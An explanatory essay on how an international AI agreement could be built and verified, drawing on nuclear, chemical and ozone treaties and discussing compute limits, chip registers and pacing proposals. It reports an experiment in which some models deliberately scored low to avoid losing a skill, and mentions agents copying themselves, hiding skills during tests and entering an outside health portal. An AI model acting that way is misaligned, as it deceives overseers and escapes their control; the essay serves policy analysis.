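By 1964 five countries had tested nuclear weapons, and President Kennedy had warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970, was meant to prevent this spread. It allows the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to keep their weapons because they tested them before 1967. In return, these five must not help other states acquire nuclear weapons and must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and gains access to peaceful nuclear technology. Almost every state has joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel, which all have nuclear weapons, never did.

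The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that the parties without weapons keep their promise, mainly by accounting for nuclear material. Its basic unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent the fissile isotope uranium-235, it is an amount containing 25 kilograms of that isotope. The plutonium figure is higher than the roughly 6 kilograms used in the Nagasaki bomb because the IAEA allows for losses in manufacture.

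The IAEA sets a detection time for each kind of material, based on how long a state would need to turn it into bomb parts.

- For separated plutonium and fresh highly enriched uranium, the goal is to detect a diversion within one month, because a state could convert them in days or weeks.
- For the same materials inside used reactor fuel, the goal is three months, because a state would first have to extract them by remote control behind heavy shielding.
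- For low-enriched uranium, the goal is one year, because a state would have to enrich it further.

Inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements, and they leave seals and cameras in place. This kind of bookkeeping works because taking plutonium out of a store reduces the amount left there.

Iraq showed that a state can cheat on a treaty while its records of nuclear material balance. It was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA regularly inspected its declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly in buildings at the same research centre they had been visiting. The records had balanced because Iraq never entered the secret material in them.

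The IAEA responded in 1997 by approving the Additional Protocol, a model agreement. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including its uranium mines and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit places that the state has not declared as holding nuclear material, usually at 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces for particles that reveal past enrichment. More than 140 states have brought such a protocol into force, but doing so remains voluntary.

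North Korea joined the treaty in 1985. When inspectors analysed samples in 1992, they found signs that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused them access to two suspicious sites and in March 1993 gave the three months' notice required for withdrawal, but suspended it a day before it took effect. It announced its withdrawal again in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The IAEA had detected the deception and reported it to the Security Council, whose members could not agree on measures strong enough to stop the programme. The case is a warning that good verification doesn't help an AI treaty much unless the parties have decided in advance how to respond to violations.

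Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than President Kennedy feared. The Non-Proliferation Treaty accounts for only part of this, because American alliances also gave countries such as Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb. The treaty's weakest part is the promise of disarmament, which the five recognised nuclear powers have not fulfilled after more than half a century.

### American and Russian missiles

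The IAEA does not limit the arsenals of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union limited theirs through treaties with each other, and the INF Treaty of 1987 had the most intrusive inspections up to that time. In the early 1980s both countries had missiles in Europe that could hit their targets within minutes, leaving leaders little time to decide whether an alarm was false. The treaty banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A total ban is easy to apply because a single such missile proves a violation.

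Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* reports that the United States destroyed 846 missile systems and the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many, but in return the United States eliminated missiles that could reach Soviet territory, while Soviet missiles in this class mainly threatened America's allies.

In the first 60 days of inspections, American teams made 114 visits covering 129 Soviet sites, and Soviet teams made 31 visits, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Each side could then make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years (the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*).

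Visits were not enough at the Votkinsk plant in the Urals, which had assembled the banned SS-20 and went on making the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile. *A Status Report on INF Inspections* explains that the two missiles looked much alike from outside, so the United States insisted on monitoring everything that left the plant. Up to 30 American inspectors lived outside its gates, and a Soviet team did the same at a plant in Utah. This is a useful precedent for AI, because one data centre can run both permitted and forbidden training. But AI inspectors would have a harder job, because the two kinds of training look the same from outside the building, whereas the inspectors at Votkinsk could measure a missile.

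According to The Jerusalem Post's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, after 13 years, but the treaty's missile ban continued. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and neither side still had the right to inspect. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

New START, signed in 2010, limited long-range nuclear forces. According to CFR's *Nukes Without Limits*, each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and have up to 800 launchers. By convention, each bomber counted as one warhead, although it could carry many, because inspectors could count aircraft far more easily than the bombs they might carry.

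The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the limits. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, the US government later thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit at times in 2024, but had "high confidence" that there had been no large-scale breach. The limits therefore held fairly well for some years without inspections, though both countries could still watch missile bases by satellite and neither could expand its forces quickly.

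New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called the treaty a "bad deal", and Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno said that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was inappropriate, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). The administration wanted to include China, which has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have about 4,000 each.

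Little has followed New START's expiry. On the day it expired, there were reports that Washington and Moscow would act in good faith and discuss an update over the next six months (Albertson, *Taking a Deep Breath after the New START Treaty Expires*, 2026). When the six months were up, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (*Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

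Trump, Xi and Putin then met in Shenzhen on 19 November and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no date and announced no arms control talks. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

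China refuses to join the United States and Russia in limiting nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. A country that is behind in AI could object to a freeze for the same reason. An AI agreement would be easier in one respect, because the two leading countries could start without a third. But the United States and Russia had negotiated nuclear limits for fifty years and still let the last of them expire without a replacement.

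### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Poison gas killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and in 1988 Iraq used it to kill thousands of Kurdish civilians at Halabja. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of chemical weapons but not their possession. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans both for all 193 parties. They have destroyed all the stocks they declared, about 72,000 tonnes. The United States finished last, in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline.

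Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention has a general-purpose criterion, so its ban also covers unlisted chemicals. Its lists, called schedules, determine what companies must declare and where inspectors go. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use, and a state may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which can be used to make ink or mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. A company must declare a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of phosgene a year, and inspectors can visit if it makes more than 200 tonnes.

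Before the pandemic, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carried out about 240 industry inspections a year. Most of the plants belong to private companies, and the industry helped test the inspections in advance, partly to protect its trade secrets. Companies also wanted their countries to join the Chemical Weapons Convention because, since 2000, it has barred parties from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with states outside it.

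A party that suspects cheating can demand a challenge inspection at any site in another party's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse, though it may cover equipment unrelated to the accusation. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No state has ever requested one. An accuser would risk finding nothing, revealing its intelligence sources and facing a challenge in return. The right may still deter some cheating, but the longer states leave it unused, the more hostile the first request will seem. An AI treaty would do better to make surprise visits routine, so that a visit would not amount to an accusation.

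Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus and while the United States was threatening air strikes. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but did not declare everything. Government forces later dropped chlorine on towns. Chlorine is not on the convention's schedules, because it is needed to purify water, but using it as a weapon still violated the general-purpose criterion. In April 2017 a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW held the government responsible, and Russia vetoed an extension of the team's mandate.

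The Convention's members then took two steps by majority vote that would have been impossible under a consensus rule. In 2018 they gave the OPCW itself the power to say who had carried out a chemical attack in Syria, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. These steps established the facts but punished the Syrian government very lightly.

### The Montreal Protocol

Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging gases, though many had little interest in the problem at first. The protocol banned trade in the gases with countries outside the agreement, which gave refrigerator makers good reason to want their governments to join. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund that paid the extra costs. China and India both joined after the fund was created. Chemical companies had also found substitutes, so people could stop using the gases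 and still have refrigeration.

An AI agreement could copy the trade measures and the fund, but there is no obvious substitute for a more capable model. A developer that wants a system for designing drugs can't switch to a safer product that works equally well.

The Protocol also has an unusual procedure for keeping up with science. The parties first try to agree by consensus on faster cuts in gases the treaty already covers. If they fail, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The decision binds every party without new ratification. Negotiators of an AI treaty could use the same procedure to lower a compute threshold as training methods improve.

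### An IAEA for AI

Støre compared the AI institution he wanted to the IAEA, a comparison OpenAI's leaders had already made in 2023. If the comparison means that states could inspect AI as they inspect uranium, whether it holds depends on how similar AI and uranium are.

| | Bomb material | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Few countries can enrich uranium or separate plutonium | Few companies make the best chips, but they sell millions a year | Few developers can train a frontier model, but anyone can store one |
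| Visibility | Emits radiation, and production leaves traces | Large data centres need a lot of power, but a single chip is easy to hide | Fit on a small drive and look like any other data |
| Copying | Impossible | Needs an advanced chip factory | Takes hours at most and leaves the original in place |
| Civilian value | Small, since most reactors run on weaker fuel | Very large, with the same chips doing permitted and dangerous work | Very large, with the same model doing both |

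Model weights are the component of advanced AI least like bomb material. If a thief takes 8 kilograms of plutonium, the next inventory will show that it is missing, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. IAEA-style accounting would therefore be useless for weights once they had left a developer's servers.

Chips are a better match, but Hatz reports that even some supporters of controlling them concede that chips are harder to detect than uranium and that the release of model weights has no nuclear parallel. One study in the review argues that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear treaties if governments concentrated on chips and developed the verification methods early.

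The IAEA's two numbers, the significant quantity and the detection time, can be adapted to AI chips. A leading chip of 2023, running at 40 per cent of full speed, needs about 2.9 million days to perform 10^26 FLOP. If inspectors counted chips every 90 days, a state with about 32,000 hidden chips could finish a training run of that size between visits. The significant quantity would therefore be about 32,000 chips, and the detection time 90 days. But the number of chips would keep changing, whereas 8 kilograms of plutonium will still be enough for a bomb in fifty years. If better training methods halved the necessary computation every year, a run that needed 32,000 chips in 2026 would need 1,000 in 2031.

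Civilian use is the hardest difference between nuclear technology and AI for a treaty to address. Most power reactors run on uranium with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while a weapon normally uses about 90 per cent, so a country can have nuclear electricity without holding bomb material. Nobody has found a similar physical line between an AI system that is merely useful and one that people could not stop.

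Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, while the leading powers keep theirs. An AI agreement on that pattern would inspect everyone except the United States and China. It might slow the spread of dangerous models, but it would not restrain the laboratories most likely to lose control of one. The INF Treaty is a better precedent for restraining those laboratories, because it had the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other.

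People can learn from these institutions without believing that the technologies are alike. ITWeb reports that Guterres, speaking to the General Assembly in September 2026, compared AI with how Cold War rivals managed nuclear weapons, by setting up ways to avoid misunderstandings and prevent catastrophe. That comparison requires only two rivals who both fear a disaster. Hatz similarly argues that negotiators can learn from nuclear history what will not work for AI, precisely because AI is different. Iraq, for example, showed that inspectors need access to undeclared sites from the start, a lesson that applies to hidden data centres as well as hidden enrichment plants.

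These institutions also took a long time to build. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953, the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed 17 years later, and inspectors did not get the Additional Protocol until 1997. States acted much faster after the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until a Swedish power station detected the fallout. States then negotiated a convention through the IAEA that requires a country to notify others at once of a nuclear accident whose effects could cross their borders, and it was in force by the end of October. A similar convention for AI would cover agents that escape into another country's systems, and it would not require anyone to count chips or agree on who may build which systems.

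## What an agreement could restrict

States would have to restrict choices people make before control of an AI system is lost, such as the size of a training run. Nobody sets out to lose control, so a ban on that alone would not make clear what anyone should do differently. Each of the sample rules below would restrict some harmless activity and allow some dangerous activity.

| What the rule restricts | Sample rule | A harmless case it catches | A dangerous case it misses |
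|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | Nobody may use AI to attack computer systems | A bank that has an agent attack its own systems to find weak spots | An agent that attacks a system although nobody told it to |
| Behaviours | No AI system may copy itself to a computer that its operator has not approved | An agent that moves to a back-up server its operator forgot to approve | An agent that persuades an employee to copy it |
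| Capabilities | No developer may release a model that passes an agreed hacking test | A model that a security company wants for finding and repairing flaws | A model that hides its skill during the test |
| Training compute | Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP | A very large model that only designs proteins | A smaller model that developers trained with better methods |
| Chips | Nobody may keep more than 16 H100 chips outside a registered site | A hospital with three eight-chip servers for reading scans | A dangerous model running on eight chips |
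| Research | Nobody may look for cheaper ways to train general-purpose models | A university that wants to cut its electricity bill | Better prompts and tools that make an existing model more capable |
| Superintelligence | Nobody may build AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work | A system of that kind that people can reliably switch off | A system that exceeds people only at hacking and evading detection |

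### Uses and behaviours

A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that an agreement would forbid outright. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, among them Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Maria Ressa announced at the UN. They asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", but did not specify the lines, which let people with very different worries sign the same text. The organisers suggested examples, including AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, systems that copy themselves without permission and systems that people cannot shut down immediately. Choosing the lines, the hardest part, was left to governments, which have not reached such an agreement.

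Red lines remain applicable as AI development methods change. A ban on AI systems copying themselves without permission, for example, would cover the same behavior in 2036 as in 2026.

But a treaty binds states, so an AI agent that crosses a red line on behaviour does not itself violate the treaty. The drafters would have to decide when a state is responsible for what an agent does. If a state broke the treaty whenever an agent from its territory crossed the line, the United States would have been in breach when OpenAI's agent entered the Australian health portal. Governments that expect more such incidents might refuse to sign. If a state broke the treaty only by failing to take reasonable precautions, more governments would sign, but they would argue after each incident about what was reasonable. The more lenient rule is probably better, provided that the treaty lists the precautions, such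 as isolating agents during tests and logging what they do.

A red line on behaviour also takes effect late, because no one can invoke it until someone has seen the behaviour. That is acceptable if people can still stop the agent. To prevent an irreversible loss of control, a rule has to apply when a system becomes capable of crossing the line, before it does so.

### Capabilities and the tests for them

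A capability threshold is a limit defined by what a model can do. States could agree, for example, that a developer must stop work on a model if it copies itself to an outside server in more than 5 of 100 trials. Such a rule targets the danger more directly than other limits, but it is only as reliable as the trials.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 for such agreements. It reports that nobody yet knows how to design valid, reliable and comprehensive tests of AI models, and that Britain's AI Security Institute has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

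Tests also saturate, meaning new models all score near the top and the test no longer distinguishes between them. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 44 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4 about 86 per cent in 2023. A treaty with a threshold of 85 per cent would soon have covered nearly every new model, including many harmless ones. States would then have had to agree on a harder exam and replace it again after a few years.

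A model may also behave differently when tested. In 2024 Apollo Research, a London group that studies deceptive AI, gave several models an arithmetic test after letting them find a note saying developers would remove the skill if they scored high. Some models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, deliberately scored lower than they could. The experiment was artificial, but a real capability threshold would create the same incentive, because a high score would stop the model's release.

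Luca Righetti, a researcher whose argument Scholefield and colleagues discuss, thinks that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but that a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because exam answers can overstate how much practical help it gives. He therefore wants tests that would convince a sceptical official, such as a controlled trial with real novices. This reasoning is sensible for misuse, but for loss of control, failing a test is weaker evidence of safety, because a model that hides an ability also fails.

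When safety tests are poor, requiring a government to show that a model is dangerous lets almost everything through, while requiring the developer to supply "affirmative evidence of safety", as Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose, blocks almost everything. Much of the dispute between supporters of regulation and supporters of a ban is about who should bear the burden of proof when tests can't settle whether a model is safe.

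Developers could apply even a perfect test only to a model they had already begun to train. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* therefore limits computation. MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which wrote it, would have preferred to limit capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do.

### Measuring a training run

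A compute threshold is a limit stated in FLOP or in numbers of chips. Developers can estimate the FLOP of a training run in advance with a simple formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A token is a word or part of a word in the training data. For each token, the computer uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition to produce the model's prediction, then needs about four more operations to calculate how to adjust the weight. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The 10,000-chip cluster described earlier would finish in about 18 days.

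Some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and only those active weights count when estimating training compute. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion per token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Putting all 671 billion weights into the formula would give a figure about 18 times too high, so a treaty would have to specify which weights to count.

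Proposals differ widely on where the limit should be. *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) would apply rules from 10^21 FLOP. According to Scholefield and colleagues, other proposals start at 10^23, 10^24 or 10^25. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and President Biden's 2023 order, which President Trump later revoked, required reports above 10^26. The 70-billion-weight model would exceed the limits in most treaty proposals but fall below both legal thresholds. Nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous, so each number mainly reflects how cautious its author is.

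### Why a fixed limit loosens

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. The table shows how this rate, or a factor of six, would affect a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

| Years after the treaty starts | A 10^24 run matches an original run of (3-fold) | A 10^24 run matches an original run of (6-fold) | Limit that would still exclude the same models (3-fold) | Limit that would still exclude the same models (6-fold) |
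|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 |

After three years at the slower rate, a developer could legally train a model that would originally have taken 27 times the permitted computation. At the faster rate, it would be 216 times. To keep prohibiting the same models, the parties would have to lower the limit every year.

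Progress is also uneven. MIRI's team cites an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about 7-fold. Another jump of that size could make a limit obsolete between two meetings of the parties. Miotti and Wasil would have the parties review the threshold at least once a year. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues quote, suggest revising such thresholds every couple of months, which is faster than most treaty bodies work. MIRI's draft would let the head of its technical agency change a limit immediately when delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it.

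Computation after training weakens the limit further. Many recent models work through a problem at length before they answer, and a model that uses more computation at this stage can match one that had more training. Producing one token takes about two operations per active weight, so the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP that trained the 70-billion-weight model could also produce about 45 trillion tokens with it. None of this would count towards a training limit. If it did count, a popular homework helper might exceed the limit simply by having millions of users.

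For these reasons, a compute threshold is a poor dividing line between safe and dangerous models. It is much better as a trigger for closer examination, since a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts and officials can check the figure against the chips. Heim and Koessler treat the threshold as an "initial filter".

### MIRI's draft: compute, chips and research together

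Because any single limit has gaps, the draft agreement by MIRI's Technical Governance Team combines several. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must hand over the training code and give inspectors supervised access to the data. An American and a Chinese inspector must then both approve the run in writing at the site. Developers need no permission for runs below 10^22 FLOP.

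The draft also requires any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a facility that its government has declared. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these chips, and would update the register at least every 90 days. The number 16 follows from the training limits. At 40 per cent of full speed, 16 H100s need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, so someone with an unregistered cluster of that size could break the rule on small runs fairly easily. Training a forbidden model, which takes at least 10^24 FLOP, would need about five years.

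If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, the equivalent chip limit after three years would be less than one H100, and inspectors would have to monitor home computers. MIRI's team doubts that this is possible and considers it morally undesirable to try. The draft therefore also restricts research that makes general AI models more capable or that would undermine verification. Developers may use only methods on an approved list for their larger training runs. The team calls such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but sees no other way to keep the limits effective.

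This is consistent, but a durable compute limit would require inspectors to judge ideas as well as machines, because a scientist who found a way to train a medical model with less compute might also have found a way to train a dangerous one with less. The draft lets the technical agency exempt medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests, even above 10^24 FLOP. That would probably help a project such as ESM3, a 2024 protein-design model that took slightly more than 10^24 FLOP to train, but its developers would first have to convince officials chosen by the United States and China.

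The draft's biggest gap is that models already trained could go on running. By the team's count, 50 to 100 models had exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The team acknowledges that if a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, an agreement would also have to control its use, with more intrusive measures. Models in 2026 have broken into other organisations' systems, so it would be wise to include some of these controls from the start in an agreement signed in 2027. The draft also leaves details such as the exact definition of an AI chip to later annexes, and the team describes its numbers as guesses.

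### Superintelligence as such

A ban on superintelligence directly targets what its supporters fear, but nobody can safely test whether a system qualifies. MIRI's draft defines superintelligence as AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". To make this definition usable, the draft treats anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence. That would include a company that secretly trained a translation program above those limits, even if its plans were harmless.

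ControlAI, a campaign group that Miotti heads, also wants a prohibition. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". *A Narrow Path*, which he wrote with three co-authors in 2024, is more detailed. It proposes forbidding the development of superintelligence for 20 years, along with AI systems that can break out of their environment and systems that improve other AI at machine speed. It also proposes licensing work on less capable models. The two additional bans would be more useful to an inspector than the ban on superintelligence, but officials would still need to test whether a system can break out, with all the problems that such tests have.

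Supporters of a ban disagree about how long it should last. A public statement from October 2025, quoted in MIRI's draft, calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and "strong public buy-in". MIRI's team would want researchers to solve AI control problems reliably for years before the parties lifted their limits, and thinks this could take decades. In the United States, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A treaty with an end condition would be easier to sign, but the parties would need to agree on who decides whether the condition has been met. One sceptical government could prolong the ban indefinitely if the decision required consensus, while governments that were still worried might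 be outvoted under majority rule.

A ban in these terms probably works best as a treaty's stated aim, backed by measurable limits. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly pairs its general-purpose criterion with lists of chemicals.

### Licences and conditional pauses

Some proposals would let developers continue their work if they pass an audit. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues recommend, would require close oversight of models above a compute threshold. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's protection against theft and how the company makes decisions. An international network of AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

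This is a sensible division of labour, because it uses computation only to select models for examination. It also suits governments that disagree about the danger, since a sceptical government can sign expecting most models to pass. But these governments may disagree about how to respond to the first difficult result. The institutes would have to order a pause based on tests that cannot prove a model safe, so the treaty would be much stronger if the parties had agreed beforehand which results require a pause.

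Licensing, which Bengio urged at the Security Council, reverses the default by barring developers from proceeding without a licence. Stanciuc reports that Bengio also said developers can slow down, rejecting their claim that they would if they were not trapped in a race.

The timing of the licence matters as much as the examination, because a licence required only for release would miss escapes during training, as would the testing rule in the Call for Control. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, proposes a second licence before development to close that gap, and wants companies to guarantee that their systems are controllable. No developer can honestly give that guarantee with present tests, so a regulator who insisted on it would refuse every application. A regulator who accepted a developer's best estimate instead would be applying something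 close to the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. A licensing treaty would need to state how much evidence of controllability a developer must provide.

### Limiting the pace

Dario Amodei wants developers to slow down but rejects a pause. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and that democratic governments seek to coordinate with authoritarian ones. His main worries were the Hugging Face breach and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly build their own successors.

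Amodei's proposals of 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), are firmer. They outline legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and a slower advance of the frontier overall. Common Dreams reports that the government could block models that testers found unsafe, that companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing, and that a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build the next one.

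The waiting period restricts the time between model generations, which none of the other proposals measures. If a developer completed a new model every six months and relied on each one to build the next, the wait would lengthen the cycle to eight or nine months. The real delay would be smaller, since staff and older models could continue the work during the wait. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that Anthropic has adopted a voluntary wait of only 14 days and has postponed the main training of its next model by six weeks, until January 2027.

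In response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and that the industry should not regulate itself. The November proposals partly address his objection by giving a government the power to block a model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the proposals but expects that a company could easily write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed little. He adds that the embedded evaluators are not getting an employee's full access, because companies want to protect their trade secrets.

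Amodei's plan leaves out what China would gain from a treaty based on it. He wants coordination with Beijing, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants restrictions on China's chips, and he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. Still, a country that is behind is more likely to accept a waiting period than a freeze, because a waiting period would let it catch up.

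An agreement would also need to define what a new model may not do while it waits. A broad definition would stop a programmer from asking the model to fix an error in the training software, while a narrow one would let the developer move the work to a slightly older model. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid progress through automated research and to prepare ways of verifying them. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to prepare for pacing such research through international coordination. Guidelines would not bind either country, but officials could use them to try out a definition before putting it in a treaty.

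## How compliance could be verified

Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody may train a model above a certain compute threshold. Each country's inspectors would have to detect any significant violation by the other before training ended, because finished weights are easy to copy and hide. They would also have to do this without learning the other side's trade or military secrets, which is difficult because the access that helps them detect violations can also expose those secrets.

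A violator could either misuse chips that inspectors know about or use chips they don't know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), bases its verification scheme on this distinction. States would declare their large data centres and the work done there. Inspectors would check that the declarations were true and the work was allowed, and they would also look for undeclared chips and work. Violators will exploit the weakest check, so even perfect monitoring of declared sites would achieve little if a large hidden site could go unnoticed.

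Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an early scheme of this kind. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights they were training. Developers would keep records proving how the training had produced those weights, and governments would monitor the chip supply so that nobody could secretly collect a large number. Baker and colleagues combine technical checks with information from people. Their six layers of verification are security features inside chips, devices that tap a data centre's network, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, so verification could still work if one layer failed.

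### Counting chips

A chip register lists who owns each AI chip and where it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), favours tracking chips over searching for data centres, because few factories make AI chips and most data centres contain none. Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, which would make tracking easier. As a last resort, the parties could halt production at any factory they could not track.

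A register does not show what a chip is doing, and it has to begin with a count of existing chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

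Inspectors could also check a chip's location by timing its replies to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second proves that the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate this method as highly effective against smuggling, though it reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious because they assume that the cheater is a powerful state, which might extract the key and use it to fake the chip's location.

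### How small a site inspectors would have to find

An H100 chip running at 40 per cent of full speed performs about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day. Training a model with 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, would take about 290 of these chips running for 100 days. Training one with 10^26 FLOP would take about 29,000 chips for the same period. The million chips that might remain untraced are more than 30 times that number. The first count would have to include about 99.86 per cent of all AI chips to leave fewer than 29,000 missing.

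A first count is unlikely to be that complete, so inspectors would also have to look for hidden sites. Seen from above, a data centre differs from other buildings mainly in its cooling equipment. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's description of that equipment and the time each site would need for a forbidden run.

| Hidden H100 chips | Power | What someone outside could see | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
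|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.02 MW | Nothing unusual | 5 years | 500 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 80 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | A cooling plant far too large for the building | 3 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large plant that is difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 29 days |

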